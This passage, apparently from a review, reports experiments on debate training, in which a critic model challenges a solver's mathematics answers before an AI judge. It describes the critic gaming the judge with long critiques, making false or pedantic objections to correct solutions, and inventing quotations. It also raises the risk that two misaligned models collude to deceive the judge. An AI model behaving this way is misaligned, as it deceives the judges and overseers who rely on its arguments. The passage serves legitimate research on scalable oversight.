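Bob also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs without a word limit, his critiques grew much longer and he won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues attribute this to the judge's preference for long text. In a blog post with the same title, Brown-Cohen and Kenton add that Alice's accuracy collapsed. Limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words prevented the collapse but may have kept Bob from explaining subtle errors.

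Even with the limit, Bob rarely conceded by the end of training. In most runs, his instructions were to confirm correct solutions, but his reward increased whenever the judge rejected one. He learned to complain about ambiguous wording, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex. He seldom won a majority of the eight verdicts this way, but he gained an eighth of a point for each one he won. Under a majority rule, he would usually have gained nothing. This fits the coin-toss argument, because Bob has the weaker case when Alice is right and gains from any doubt he can create.

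Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept that Bob may lie, because the developer keeps only Alice's first answer after training. Bob's task is to challenge her solutions as strongly as possible. But his false objections can still lower the reward for correct solutions, so they are harmless only if Alice gains more by being right than by preparing for bad arguments.

Another experiment weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its responses to fewer than 50 words. Bob then often invented quotations or mistakes, and a single critique did less to keep the judge reliable. When Alice could reply to Bob, her accuracy recovered almost to the level reached with the ordinary judge and one critique. With the ordinary judge, a reply did not help further.

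Other changes to the judging did not help. Asking the judge to choose between two solutions led to faster exploitation than asking it to assess one. Debates that allowed draws, or that used a critic that was not trained alongside Alice, did no better than the single-policy version. Kenton and colleagues conclude that training both sides together is essential. But they also cite an experiment that selected the best of several arguments instead of training the models, and there optimising the critic added little.

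Kenton and colleagues also found that exploits carried over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill did. When they trained on a fifth of the data, the gap between training and validation rewards widened much more with reference answers than with the judge. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar across problems, while mathematical skills are more specific. A policy could therefore learn an exploit from a few problems and use it widely.

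The benefit of debate also depends on the judge's ability. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, compared debate with *consultancy*, in which the judge hears only one model's argument. Debate helped weak judges only above a certain level of ability. Kenton and colleagues describe another training experiment, on easier mathematics problems, in which debate made solutions more accurate but the critic increasingly misled the judge.

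Mathematics problems have definite answers, so a judge can sometimes detect a false objection by solving the problem itself. Detecting false objections may be much harder when judging the quality of an essay or a research plan. Debate also depends on both sides trying to win. Brown-Cohen and Kenton warn that two models that were already misaligned could cooperate to deceive the judge, and then neither would point out the other's mistakes.
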